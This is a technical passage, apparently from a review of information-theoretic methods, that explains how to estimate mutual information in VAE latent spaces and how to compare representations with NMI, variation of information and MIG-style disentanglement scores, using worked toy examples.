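The inner average is roughly the share of the sample that can't be distinguished from image $i$ using the code. If an image overlaps completely with one eighth of the sample and not at all with the rest, its row contributes $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits. Murphy and colleagues give the formula correctly in their appendix but leave out the minus sign in the main text. Without it the inequality still holds but is useless, because the right-hand side is never above zero.

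The lower bound comes from Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*. They studied the entropy of mixtures, which are distributions made by averaging simpler ones. The aggregated posterior is a mixture. They prove that replacing the overlap $\text{BC}_{ij}$ with $e^{-D_{KL}}$ gives an upper bound, where $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence from posterior $i$ to posterior $j$ in nats. The table shows both bounds for the two-image dataset, with spreads of 1 and various distances between the means.

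| Distance between means | Overlap | Lower bound (bits) | True information (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At a distance of 2, for instance, both rows of the matrix average $(1 + 0.61)/2 = 0.80$, and $-\log_2 0.80$ is 0.32. The bounds are nearly equal when the posteriors are far apart and loose when they partly overlap. Kolchinsky and Tracey found the same pattern in mixtures of 100 Gaussians, and they prove that both bounds become exact when the posteriors form tight, well-separated groups. Partial overlap is common in a strongly penalised VAE, so the fingerprint will often understate the information in its dimensions.

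The journal version of Kolchinsky and Tracey's article contains a mistake in its section on mutual information, which they corrected in a later version. They also caution that most sources misprint the general formula for this family of distances between Gaussians. A quick way to test an implementation is to check that identical posteriors give an overlap of exactly 1 and that unit-spread posteriors with means 2 apart give 0.61.

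### Two spaces together

Comparing two spaces $U$ and $V$ requires the information they share, $I(U;V)$. Estimating that directly would be hard, but the noise in one encoder is independent of the noise in the other, so once the image is known, the code $U$ tells us nothing further about $V$. It follows that

$$I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) - I(X;U,V)$$

The last term is the information that the two codes together carry about the image. Replacing $V$ in the same identity with a second, independent draw $U'$ gives the self-information of a space, $I(U;U') = 2I(X;U) - I(X;U,U')$.

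The fingerprint makes the joint term easy. Because the noise is independent, the overlap of two images in the joint space is the product of their overlaps in the separate spaces:

$$\text{BC}^{UV}_{ij} = \text{BC}^{U}_{ij} \times \text{BC}^{V}_{ij}$$

To estimate the joint information, one multiplies the two fingerprint matrices entry by entry and applies the bound again. Both fingerprints must use the same images in the same order. The same multiplication builds the fingerprint of a whole VAE space from those of its dimensions, since the noise is also independent across its dimensions. The matrix for a labeled generative factor has a 1 where two images share a value and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it entry by entry with a dimension's matrix and applying the bound gives the joint term for that dimension and factor.

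The fingerprint saves a lot of computation when there are many pairs to compare. Fifty models with ten dimensions each give 500 dimensions and 124,750 pairs. With a sample of 1,000 images, each pair takes a million multiplications, and all 500 matrices fit in about two gigabytes. Once the matrices are stored, the models don't have to be loaded again. Monte Carlo at the settings used for cars3d would require computing 3.5 billion densities for each pair. Murphy and colleagues timed the methods on nine small synthetic spaces of 64 points and found the fingerprint about 100 times faster. They also checked it on the 500 dimensions from fifty cars3d models and judged 1,000 images to be enough for dimensions that carry only a few bits.

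However, the estimate of $I(U;V)$ is no longer a bound. Each of the three terms is too low by an unknown amount. Underestimating $I(X;U)$ and $I(X;V)$ lowers the result, while underestimating $I(X;U,V)$, which is subtracted, raises it, so the result can be above or below the true value.

In the dataset of two images, with means 2 apart, two draws of the same code have an overlap of $0.61^2 = 0.37$, which gives a joint bound of 0.55 bits. The estimated self-information is $2 \times 0.316 - 0.548 = 0.08$ bits, which is too low by a factor of three, since the true value is 0.25 bits. Each term in the estimate is wrong by no more than about a third.

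Mixing the two kinds of bound gives a guaranteed range. Upper bounds for the terms that enter with a minus sign and lower bounds for the others give the bottom of the range, and the reverse gives the top. At a distance of 2, this places the self-information between −0.34 and 1.09 bits, which is too wide to be informative. At a distance of 6, the range is 0.97 to 1.00 bits. The mixed bounds are therefore mainly useful for checking whether the overlaps are in the region where the bounds are loose. NMI divides one such difference by others of the same kind, so some of the error may cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

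Monte Carlo estimates of $I(U;V)$ don't have this bias, but they combine the errors of three terms. If each term has an independent standard error of 0.01 bits, the estimate has an error of about 0.017 bits. The self-information counts one term twice, so its error is about 0.022 bits. These variances add even when the terms are subtracted. The error formula that Murphy and colleagues print subtracts the variances, which would make small differences look more certain than they are.

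### Saturation

The information estimate from a fingerprint of $M$ images cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits, because every image overlaps completely with itself and each row average is therefore at least $1/M$. For 1,000 images, the limit is 9.97 bits, however much information the space holds.

Estimates become inaccurate well before they reach the ceiling. Noiseless codes that sort a large dataset into equally common groups are a useful test case because their true information is easy to state.

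| Number of groups | True information | Expected estimate from 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 9.2 bits |
| 4,096 | 12 bits | 9.7 bits |

A real difference of 2 bits between the last two codes shrinks to half a bit. As the posteriors narrow further, the matrix becomes the identity matrix, and any two spaces that reach this point look the same. Murphy and colleagues ran into this with Burgess and colleagues' models, in which the experimenter sets the permitted KL divergence. They left the highest settings out of one comparison because the posteriors had effectively shrunk to points.

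The simplest test for saturation is to double the sample. The estimate for the code with 8 groups barely changes, whereas the estimate for 4,096 groups rises from 9.7 to 10.5 bits. If doubling the sample adds a large fraction of a bit, the estimate depends more on the sample than on the representation. The fingerprint therefore suits single dimensions, which usually carry a few bits, and Monte Carlo over the full dataset suits whole spaces. Murphy and colleagues used the two methods in this way.

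### Models without a posterior

Both methods need a probability distribution over codes for every image, which a generative adversarial network (GAN) does not supply. In a GAN, a generator turns random codes into images while a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. An InfoGAN adds an encoder trained to recover the code from a generated image. InfoGAN-CR is a later variant designed for disentanglement, and Murphy and colleagues analysed a set of these models trained on dSprites.

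For models of this kind, the encoder can be used to approximate a posterior over codes. One can draw a code, generate the image, run the encoder on it, and record how far the encoder's output is from the original code. The approximate posterior is then a Gaussian with the encoder's output as its mean and the typical error as its spread. A Gaussian suits these encoders because training with a squared-error loss amounts to assuming a Gaussian of fixed width.

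The approximation is sensitive to the choice of spread. On a dimension whose means are widely scattered relative to the noise, halving the spread adds nearly 1 bit to the estimate. A VAE learns its spreads by trading reconstruction against the penalty, but here the experimenter's procedure sets them. Comparing GANs with one another under one procedure is therefore safer than comparing their bits with a VAE's.

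### Binning and nearest neighbours

Scores that keep only the posterior means have to estimate information from a list of numbers, one per image, and a list of labels.

The oldest way to estimate this information is to divide the dimension's range into bins, count how often each bin occurs with each factor value, and compute the mutual information from the resulting table. This takes only one pass through the data, but the estimate depends on the choice of bins. The toy code that put the eight pictures at positions 1 to 8, with neighbouring pairs sharing a colour, shows how wrong the estimate can be.

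| Bins of equal width | Information about colour | Information about shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 8 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The dimension looks perfectly modular with four bins, because it is informative only about colour, but with eight bins it mixes both factors. The code is the same in every row, and the data don't determine which row is right. In a VAE, the widths of the posteriors would determine this, because they limit how precisely anyone can read the position.

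Hsu and colleagues computed their modularity and compactness scores from binned estimates for three trained models with continuous codes. They found that the binning strategy changed the scores drastically, with no clear way to choose among the strategies.

They preferred the nearest-neighbour estimator, known as KSG after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in a variant by Brian Ross that handles a continuous dimension and a discrete factor. For each image it takes these steps:

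1. Among the images with the same factor value, find the $k$-th nearest along the dimension.
2. Count how many images of any factor value lie within that distance, and call this number $m$.

With $N$ images in total and $N_y$ that share the image's factor value, the estimate in nats is

$$I(U;Y) \approx \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \langle\psi(N_y)\rangle - \langle\psi(m)\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over images and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If each factor value occupies its own stretch of the dimension, no image of another value intrudes, so $m$ equals $k$. With 1,000 images and four equally common colours, the formula then gives 2.00 bits, the full entropy of colour. If the dimension ignores colour, images of the other three colours crowd in, $m$ grows to about $4k$, and the estimate falls to about zero.

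The choice of $k$ replaces the choice of bins, and it matters much less. Hsu and colleagues repeated their test on the same three models with different values of $k$, found the scores very stable, and chose $k = 3$. They also tested DCI, a score that Eastwood and Williams built on decision trees instead of mutual information, and found that its values varied a lot with the maximum depth of the trees.

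An estimate that is stable under $k$ can still be inaccurate. When the estimator is applied to posterior means, it counts differences between means even where the posteriors overlap too much to tell them apart. Drawing one code per image from the posterior fixes this but adds some noise. The estimator is also less reliable when the dependence is strong, because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the mutual information. The 10,000 images that Hsu and colleagues used are usually enough for factors with a few dozen values, or about 5 bits. For a factor with many more values, such as the 183 car types, the estimate should be repeated with a larger sample.

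If the codes are discrete, a plain table of counts is enough to estimate the information they carry. For example, the quantised autoencoder that Hsu and colleagues proposed allows each dimension only ten values. If the table has many cells and there are few images, though, chance patterns in the counts still inflate the estimate.

### Why large values resist measurement

The ceiling on the fingerprint is a special case of a more general problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers any procedure that takes $N$ samples of two variables and, whatever their distribution, returns a lower bound on their mutual information with 99% confidence. It proves that if $N$ is at least 50, the returned value will be no more than $2\ln N + 5$ nats with a probability of at least 96%. This limit is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 34 bits for 10,000.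 If two variables share hundreds of bits, no such procedure could reliably show this from a sample of feasible size.

McAllester and Stratos also prove a tighter limit. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their separate distributions. Even if the experimenter knows the joint distribution perfectly but has only $N$ samples from the product, a lower bound on this divergence that holds for every distribution cannot reliably exceed $\ln N$ nats. For 1,000 samples, that is about 10 bits.

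The proof relies on events too rare to appear in the sample. Let $p$ be the known distribution and $q$ the sampled one, and let $m$ be a mixture that puts weight $1/N$ on $p$ and the rest on $q$. The divergence from $p$ to $m$ is at most $\ln N$, because $m$ gives every outcome at least $1/N$ of the probability that $p$ gives it. But $N$ samples from $m$ have at least a one in four chance of containing no draws from $p$, in which case they look just like samples from $q$. A procedure that must be right about $m$ therefore has to return a small number for $q$ too, however large the true divergence is.

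These theorems limit procedures that use only samples and assume nothing about the distribution. Neither condition holds for small VAEs on the standard image datasets. Their posteriors are available as formulas and the dataset is a finite list, so Monte Carlo can compute the aggregated posterior exactly, which is how it can give an estimate of 14 bits for a cars3d model. If the dataset is treated as a sample from a larger population of images, this exemption no longer holds, and the estimate measures only how well the code identifies images within the dataset.

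For variables without known densities, McAllester and Stratos propose giving up a guaranteed bound and estimating mutual information as a difference of entropies. Their estimator fits one model that predicts $X$ by itself and another that predicts $X$ from $Y$, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference, like a difference of fingerprints, is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

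They tested their estimator on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables that share 106.3 nats of information, using 128 samples at each training step. It estimated 104.2 nats. CPC, a widely used contrastive method that learns to pick the true partner out of a batch, estimated 4.85, the natural logarithm of 128. MINE, which trains a neural network to maximise a lower bound, estimated 34.6. The test somewhat favours every method because they tuned each one's settings against the true value, and their own estimator also used models well suited to Gaussian data.

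On real text, where the true mutual information is unknown, the estimator gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles. For shuffled pairs, whose true value should be about zero, it gave −2.4 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, and the gap from zero is a fair indication of the size of the error.

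## Scoring the similarity of two representation spaces

Two representation spaces that share 3 bits of information could be identical if each holds 3 bits in total, or almost unrelated if each holds 14. A similarity score therefore has to compare the information the spaces share with the total information in each. Statisticians already had such scores for clusterings, which sort the items of a dataset into groups. A clustering is a simple representation space in which the code for a picture is the noiseless label of its group.

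### Scores for clusterings

Suppose $U$ groups the eight pictures of the toy dataset by colour, while $V$ groups them by shape and by whether their colour is warm or cool. Each clustering has four groups of two pictures. The table shows how many pictures are in each combination of groups.

| | warm square | warm disc | cool square | cool disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| maroon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
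| sky blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| navy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each clustering has an entropy of 2 bits. No cell contains more than one picture, so the two labels together identify each picture and the joint entropy is 3 bits. $U$ and $V$ therefore share $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ bit, which is the distinction between warm and cool.

To put shared information on a scale from 0 to 1, Strehl and Ghosh (2002), in *Cluster Ensembles*, divided it by the geometric mean of the two entropies. The result is the normalised mutual information:

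$$\text{NMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{H(U)\,H(V)}}$$

In the example this is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 0.5$. They preferred the geometric mean because $H(U)$ is the information that $U$ shares with itself, so NMI has the same form as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. That cosine is the vectors' inner product divided by the geometric mean of each vector's inner product with itself.

NMI depends on the normaliser, so a reported value means little until the reader knows which one was used. Colour and warmth have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit and share 1 bit. Dividing by the geometric mean of the entropies gives an NMI of 0.71, and dividing by the arithmetic mean gives 0.67. *Lecture II* (Meilă, 2022) divides by their sum, which gives 0.33 and would score even identical clusterings at 0.5.

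The variation of information, which Meilă (2003), in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information*, proposed, adds up what someone loses and gains by switching from one clustering to the other:

$$\text{VI}(U,V) = H(U|V) + H(V|U) = H(U) + H(V) - 2I(U;V)$$

Switching from colour to shape-and-warmth loses the distinction between light and dark, which is 1 bit, and gains shape, which is another, so the VI is 2 bits. VI is a metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the VI between two clusterings is never greater than the sum of their VIs to any third clustering.

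Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, proved that, up to a constant factor, VI is the only reasonable score with certain additive properties. One is that the VI between two clusterings is the sum of the VI for splitting the first into its overlaps with the second and the VI for merging those overlaps into the second. Splitting the colour groups into single pictures gives 1 bit and merging these into the groups of $V$ gives another, for a total of 2 bits. Another is that a change counts in proportion to the number of pictures it affects. Splitting only the two yellow pictures by shape gives a quarter of a bit, however the other six are grouped.

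The same proof implies that a score with all these properties has no upper limit. NMI never exceeds 1 for clusterings, so it must lack at least one of the properties. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, favour a normalised distance that keeps the triangle inequality but must also lack some of the additive properties.

### What noise does to the formulas

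Both formulas use entropies, and the entropy of a noisy code includes the entropy of the noise. If an encoder ignores the picture and outputs one of eight symbols uniformly at random, its output has an entropy of 3 bits but contains no information about the picture. Entropy is a worse measure for continuous codes, because it changes when an axis is stretched and can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues start from the idea that the entropy of a clustering is also the information that the clustering conveys about the picture, $I(X;U)$. This quantity ignores pure noise, so they first substitute it for each entropy:

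$$\text{NMI}_X = \frac{I(X;U) + I(X;V) - I(X;U,V)}{\sqrt{I(X;U)\,I(X;V)}}, \qquad \text{VI}_X = 2I(X;U,V) - I(X;U) - I(X;V)$$

The subscript marks the uncorrected version, which gives the same scores as the corrected one for clusterings. With this version, though, a space whose posteriors overlap doesn't match itself. For the two images whose posteriors have a spread of 1 and means 2 apart, one draw of the code holds 0.49 bits about the image, but two draws share only 0.25 bits because their noise is independent. The space's $\text{NMI}_X$ with itself is therefore about 0.5, and its $\text{VI}_X$ is nearly half a bit.

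The repair is to normalise by what a space shares with a second, independent draw of itself, the self-information $I(U;U')$. For a noiseless code the second draw repeats the first, so $I(U;U')$, $I(X;U)$ and $H(U)$ are all the same number, and Strehl and Ghosh could have used any of them. Only $I(U;U')$ gives identical noisy spaces an NMI of 1 and a VI of 0:

$$\text{NMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{I(U;U')\,I(V;V')}}, \qquad \text{VI}(U,V) = I(U;U') + I(V;V') - 2I(U;V)$$

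To compute these scores, one replaces the shared information and the self-informations by information about the input, with the same identities that the estimators use. The numerator of the NMI is then the one in $\text{NMI}_X$, and the two factors under the root are $2I(X;U) - I(X;U,U')$ and its counterpart for $V$. In the VI the terms for single codes cancel:

$$\text{VI}(U,V) = 2\,\Big(I(X;U,V) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[I(X;V,V') + I(X;U,U')\big]\Big)$$

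VI is now twice the difference between the information a mixed pair of codes (one from each space) provides about the picture and the average information a matched pair (two codes from the same space) provides.

### A counterexample on four points

The repaired VI is no longer a metric, which Murphy and colleagues prove with three codes for four equally likely points, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The codes $U$ and $W$ each split the points into two pairs without noise, and each pair in $U$ shares one point with each pair in $W$. The code $V$ has four symbols arranged in a ring and sends each point to one of two adjacent symbols with equal probability.

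| Point | $U$ | $W$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | left | top | 1 or 2 |
| $b$ | left | bottom | 2 or 3 |
| $c$ | right | bottom | 3 or 4 |
| $d$ | right | top | 4 or 1 |

The codes $U$, $V$ and $W$ each hold 1 bit of information about the point. This is obvious for $U$ and $W$, and it is true for $V$ because each of its symbols leaves two of the four points possible.

Now consider the information they share.

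1. $U$ and $W$ share nothing, because knowing that a point is on the left does not help predict whether it is at the top. Both are noiseless, so $I(U;U')$ and $I(W;W')$ are 1 bit.
2. If $V$ gives symbol 1, the candidates are $a$ and $d$. Someone who also knows that $U$ is "left" can identify the point as $a$. If $V$ gives 2, the candidates are $a$ and $b$, and $U$ doesn't help. Each case occurs half the time, so $U$ and $V$ together hold 1.5 bits, and $I(U;V) = 1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$ bits. By symmetry, $I(V;W)$ is also 0.5 bits.
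3. Two draws of $V$ give the same symbol half the time, which leaves two candidates, and adjacent symbols the other half, which leaves one. Together they hold 1.5 bits, so $I(V;V') = 0.5$ bits.

$\text{NMI}(U,V)$ and $\text{NMI}(V,W)$ are both $0.5/\sqrt{1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.71$, while $\text{NMI}(U,W)$ is 0. $\text{VI}(U,V)$ and $\text{VI}(V,W)$ are both $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$ bits, so the path from $U$ to $W$ through $V$ is 1 bit long, but the direct distance $\text{VI}(U,W)$ is $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$ bits.

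Two spaces can both be close to a third and still share no information. Anyone who groups spaces by their VI therefore has to compare the members of each group with one another, not only with a common centre.

The unrepaired version, $\text{VI}_X$, satisfies the triangle inequality. It equals $I(X;U|V) + I(X;V|U)$, the sum of the two conditional terms that must be 0 under Almudévar and Ortega's definition of representational similarity. The information about $X$ that $U$ adds to $W$ can never exceed what $V$ adds to $W$ plus what $U$ adds to $V$, so going through an intermediate space never shortens the distance. In the example, the two steps are 1 bit each and the direct distance is 2 bits. However, $V$ is then also 1 bit away from itself.

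### Scores outside the expected range

A second drawback of the repair is that the NMI can exceed 1 and the VI can be negative. Imagine two equally likely pictures, $a$ and $b$, and two encoders that each output either a flag or nothing. The first outputs the flag half the time for $a$ and never for $b$, and the second outputs it half the time for $b$ and never for $a$. Each encoder's output holds 0.31 bits about the picture. Its self-information, the information shared by two independent draws from the same encoder for the same picture, is 0.07 bits. The two encoders' outputs share more, 0.12 bits, because both encoders never output the flag for the same picture. The NMI is therefore 1.66 and the VI is −0.10 bits.

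The VI can also be negative for Gaussian posteriors, for example when one of two pictures has a narrow posterior and the other a wide one, both centred on the same point, and the second space swaps the two widths. An NMI above 1 or a VI below 0 is therefore not always an estimation error.

A VI of 0 does not prove that two encoders have identical content either. As the second encoder flags $b$ more often, the VI rises from −0.10 bits to 0.45 bits, which it reaches when the encoder always flags $b$. The VI passes through 0 during this rise, although the two encoders never become the same.

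| Property | Normalised by $I(X;U)$ | Normalised by $I(U;U')$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy space against itself | NMI below 1, VI above 0 | NMI 1, VI 0 |
| Range of NMI | 0 to 1 | can exceed 1 |
| Range of VI | 0 or more | can be negative |
| Triangle inequality for VI | holds | can fail |

Murphy and colleagues use the version in the right-hand column. It is the sensible choice for comparing repeated training runs, where the question is usually whether two models have learned the same thing, so a perfect match should get a perfect score however noisy the posteriors are. In this version, however, 1 and 0 are the scores a space gets when compared with itself, not the limits of the scale.

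### Nine synthetic spaces

Murphy and colleagues compared their scores with existing ones on all pairs of the nine synthetic spaces they had used to time their estimators. Some of these spaces had one latent dimension and some had two. Fingerprints and Monte Carlo gave nearly the same values of NMI and VI.

The competitors were stochastic shape metrics and a version of CKA for posteriors, which compares the overlaps in the fingerprint matrices instead of inner products:

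$$\text{CKA}_{BC} = \frac{\text{Tr}(B_1 C B_2 C)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(B_1 C B_1 C)\;\text{Tr}(B_2 C B_2 C)}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the fingerprints, and multiplying by $C$ subtracts the column or row averages. For the four-point example, this gives 0.71 for $U$ with $V$ and 0 for $U$ with $W$, the same values as the NMI.

CKA and NMI also ranked the pairs of synthetic spaces similarly. The modified CKA can't be interpreted in bits, but Murphy and colleagues recommend it as an easy alternative for people who already use CKA.

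Shape metrics did not detect two kinds of similarity. Three of the nine spaces laid the data out along essentially one line, with a different geometry in each. No simple transformation turns one of these layouts into another, though a neural network could extract similar information from all three. NMI, VI and the modified CKA scored the three as similar, but shape metrics did not. Two other spaces each split the data into two groups differently and had similar information content, but shape metrics put them far apart.

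NMI and VI mostly agreed. The clearest exception was a space that was closer to a second space than to a third by NMI, but closer to the third by VI.

These results don't show that the information scores are better than the other methods, because there was no independent ranking of the 36 pairs to compare the methods with, and "similar" in the account above mostly means similar in information content, which NMI and VI measure by design. A shape metric is meant to separate a curved line from a straight one. As a more independent check, Murphy and colleagues trained a classification head on each space and compared its average predictions with the fingerprint. A classifier confuses two points where their posteriors overlap, so its confusions show which distinctions a later network could use.

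### NMI or VI

The reversal between NMI and VI occurs because VI is measured in bits, so it depends on how much information the dimensions hold. Suppose one latent dimension only separates the yellow disc of the toy dataset from the other seven pictures, and another only separates the navy square from the rest. Each holds 0.54 bits, and they share 0.03. Their NMI is 0.05, which is low, as expected, and their VI is 1.04 bits. Colour and shape-and-warmth share a whole bit but have a VI of 2 bits, so the two nearly unrelated dimensions look more alike by VI.

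If two dimensions carry no information, their variation of information (VI) is 0, which is a perfect match, but their normalized mutual information (NMI) is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0.

Murphy and colleagues found that NMI was better than VI at detecting latent dimensions with similar content, because the dimensions of a VAE carry anywhere from almost no information to several bits, and all the nearly empty ones look similar under VI.

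For whole latent spaces, they found VI more revealing. A whole space usually holds many bits, so dividing by the total, as NMI does, makes important differences look small. Two noiseless spaces of 10 bits that share 9 have an NMI of 0.9, which makes them seem close. Their VI is 2 bits, because each space holds one bit that the other lacks.

NMI also becomes unreliable when the spaces hold very little information. If two spaces each have a self-information of 0.05 bits and the estimate of their shared information has an error of 0.017 bits, the error in the NMI is at least 0.34. The error in the VI is about 0.024 bits if each term has an independent error of 0.01 bits. This matters for strongly penalised models, whose latent space may hold almost no information.

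VI and NMI are not interchangeable, even after conversion to a common scale. Murphy and colleagues converted VI into a similarity with $e^{-\text{VI}}$ and NMI into a distance with $-\log \text{NMI}$, then plotted the two scores against each other for all the pairs of latent dimensions in their ensembles. In some parts of the plot, one score hardly changed while the other varied widely. The converted VI also depends on the unit. A VI of 2 bits gives a similarity of 0.14 if the exponent is in bits and 0.25 if it is in nats.

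Neither score shows why two spaces differ. The NMI is 0.71 both for colour and warmth, where one space contains all the information in the other, and for the four-point codes $U$ and $V$, where the difference comes from noise. The calculation already requires $I(X;U)$, $I(X;V)$ and the self-informations, so they can be reported next to the score without extra computation. For colour, the information about the input and the self-information are both 2 bits, and for warmth both are 1 bit. $U$ and $V$ have equal information about the input, and the low self-information of $V$ shows that it is noisy.

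### Comparing full latent spaces

Separate training runs often divide information among their latent dimensions in different ways. The runs may have learned different things, or they may have learned the same things and arranged them differently, like the square of warm pictures before and after its 45-degree turn. Comparing the full latent spaces distinguishes between these explanations.

Murphy and colleagues did this with models that Locatello and colleagues had released. They used β-VAEs and two related methods, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, which put the extra penalty on statistical dependence between latent dimensions. For each method they used six penalty strengths and, at each strength, five models that differed only in their random starting point. They estimated all the information terms by Monte Carlo.

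The runs mostly contained the same information, whatever their starting point. On cars3d this finding is uninformative, because two saturated spaces necessarily share all 14.1 bits of information in the dataset. The NMI is therefore 1 and the VI is 0, regardless of what the models have learned.

The smallNORB models are a real test because they held at most about 12.5 of the dataset's 15.6 bits, so two runs could have kept different parts of the information. FactorVAE runs differed more from one another as the penalty grew. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the difference between runs neither rose nor fell steadily with the penalty.

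One plausible reason for this uneven pattern is that a weak penalty lets each run keep nearly everything, so the runs differ little. A moderate penalty forces each run to drop something, and different runs may drop different things. Under a strong penalty, perhaps only the properties that matter most for reconstruction survive, and these are the same in every run. Murphy and colleagues did not test this explanation.

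Five models make ten pairs, and the plotted value is an average of the ten scores, with more weight on the more precise ones. Its error bar reflects only the Monte Carlo noise in each score. It does not include the spread between pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in four of them. A short error bar means that the ten scores are precise, but training five other models could still give a different average.

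Murphy and colleagues also followed β-VAEs during training on cars3d, smallNORB and celebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, again with five runs per setting. On all three datasets, the runs became less similar at about the time the total information in their latent spaces rose sharply. They then converged and held nearly the same information until the end of training. On smallNORB, the size of the temporary drop in similarity changed steadily with β, but the similarity at the end of training did not.

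Presumably the runs learn the same properties at slightly different times. Burgess and colleagues' model learned the factors of dSprites one after another, and if several runs go through such a sequence at different speeds, they will be at different stages partway through training. Whatever the cause, comparing models before they finish training can make them look more different than they will be at the end.

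With the exception of some smallNORB settings, then, the second explanation fits better: the runs learned much the same things and arranged them differently.

### Model fusion as a test of the normalisers

A similarity score can also serve as a training objective, and a flawed score will then produce visibly poor results. In 2002, Strehl and Ghosh used NMI this way to combine several clusterings of the same objects, such as a company's existing customer segmentations, without access to the underlying data. They fixed the number of groups in advance and searched for the clustering with the highest average NMI to the given ones.

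Murphy and colleagues applied the idea to latent spaces in a toy problem whose only generative factor was periodic, like hue. They trained 250 small β-VAEs, each with a single latent dimension, on points from a circle. One dimension cannot represent a circle without a break, so each model gave very different codes to some neighbouring points. The breaks fell in different places in different models, and the researchers hoped that a combination of models would have none.

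The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose 200 evenly spaced points on the circle and compute each model's fingerprint for them.
2. Give each of the 200 points an adjustable Gaussian posterior in a new space with two latent dimensions.
3. Compute the fingerprint of the new space and its average similarity to the fingerprints of the models.
4. Adjust the Gaussians by gradient descent to raise this average, and repeat steps 3 and 4, 20,000 times in all.

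After the first step, neither the data nor the models play any further part.

Murphy and colleagues measured the continuity of the fused space, which is high if neighbouring hues have similar posteriors all the way round the circle. With either NMI or $e^{-\text{VI}}$ as the objective, continuity improved as they added models, and the space came to reproduce the circle. When they maximised the plain average of the mutual information, the posteriors scattered until all 200 points were distinguishable, and the space no longer reproduced the circle.

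The failure occurs because mutual information depends only on the information a space shares with the models, so any extra information in the space does not lower its score. A space that identifies each of the 200 points holds $\log_2 200 = 7.64$ bits and shares all of each model's information, so no other space can score higher. The normalising terms remove this advantage. Against a noiseless model of 3 bits, such a space has an NMI of $3/\sqrt{7.64 \times 3} = 0.63$ and a VI of 4.64 bits, while a copy of the model has an NMI of 1 and a VI of 0.

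Strehl and Ghosh could prevent this kind of inflation by fixing the number of groups. A continuous space has no such number, so the normaliser alone must prevent the inflation.

The experiment is small, and its success depended on the breaks falling in different places in different models. Murphy and colleagues point out that other flaws may not vary in this way. If every model in an ensemble had the same flaw, the fused space would have it too.

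## Scoring latent dimensions against known factors

If the factors have labels, one can compare every latent dimension with every factor to test whether a model gives each factor its own dimension.

A factor's labels sort the pictures into groups. These groups form a noiseless clustering, so one can compare a factor with a latent dimension like any other pair of spaces. The factor's self-information is its entropy, which in the toy dataset is 2 bits for colour and 1 bit for shape.

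NMI is awkward for this comparison, because it also falls when the dimension holds something besides the factor. A dimension with eight levels, one per picture, holds everything there is to know about colour. Its NMI with colour is only $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} = 0.82$, because it also holds shape. It is simpler to record how much of each factor a dimension holds and to deal with mixing afterwards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, did this by dividing by the factor's entropy alone:

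$$T_{jk} = \frac{I(Z_j;Y_k)}{H(Y_k)}$$

This is the factor-normalised information, which is the information that dimension $Z_j$ holds about factor $Y_k$ divided by the factor's entropy. Hsu and colleagues use the same normaliser and call the result NMI. They chose it because it gives the share of the factor's entropy that the dimension removes, on a scale from 0 to 1 for any model. It also avoids computing the entropy of a continuous dimension.

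Suppose a model of the toy dataset has three latent dimensions and this table:

| Latent dimension | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$ | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| $Z_2$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $Z_3$ | 0.0 | 0.4 |

A latent dimension is modular if its row has one large entry and zeros elsewhere, and a factor is compactly encoded if its column has the same pattern. The scores below differ in how they turn rows or columns into a single number.

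### Gaps: MIG and MIG-sup

The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, measures compactness. For each factor it subtracts the second-largest entry in the column from the largest, then averages over the $K$ factors:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\max_j T_{jk} - \text{second}_j\, T_{jk}\Big)$$

Colour has a gap of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Shape has a gap of 0, because the two dimensions most informative about it hold equal amounts of information. The MIG is the mean of these gaps, 0.40.

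Chen and colleagues wanted the gap to detect two faults. It shrinks if the space is rotated away from the factors, because several dimensions then hold a fair amount of information about each factor. It also shrinks if a second dimension repeats the information in the best one. In their dSprites evaluation, they scored scale, rotation and position and treated shape as noise, so these scores don't show how well the models separated shape.

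MIG does not detect two factors in one dimension. If the eight-level dimension sits next to two empty ones, both columns read 1, 0, 0 and the MIG is a perfect 1. Li, Murkute and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*, added MIG-sup to cover this case. It takes the same gap along each row and averages over the $n$ dimensions:

$$\text{MIG-sup} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\max_k T_{jk} - \text{second}_k\, T_{jk}\Big)$$

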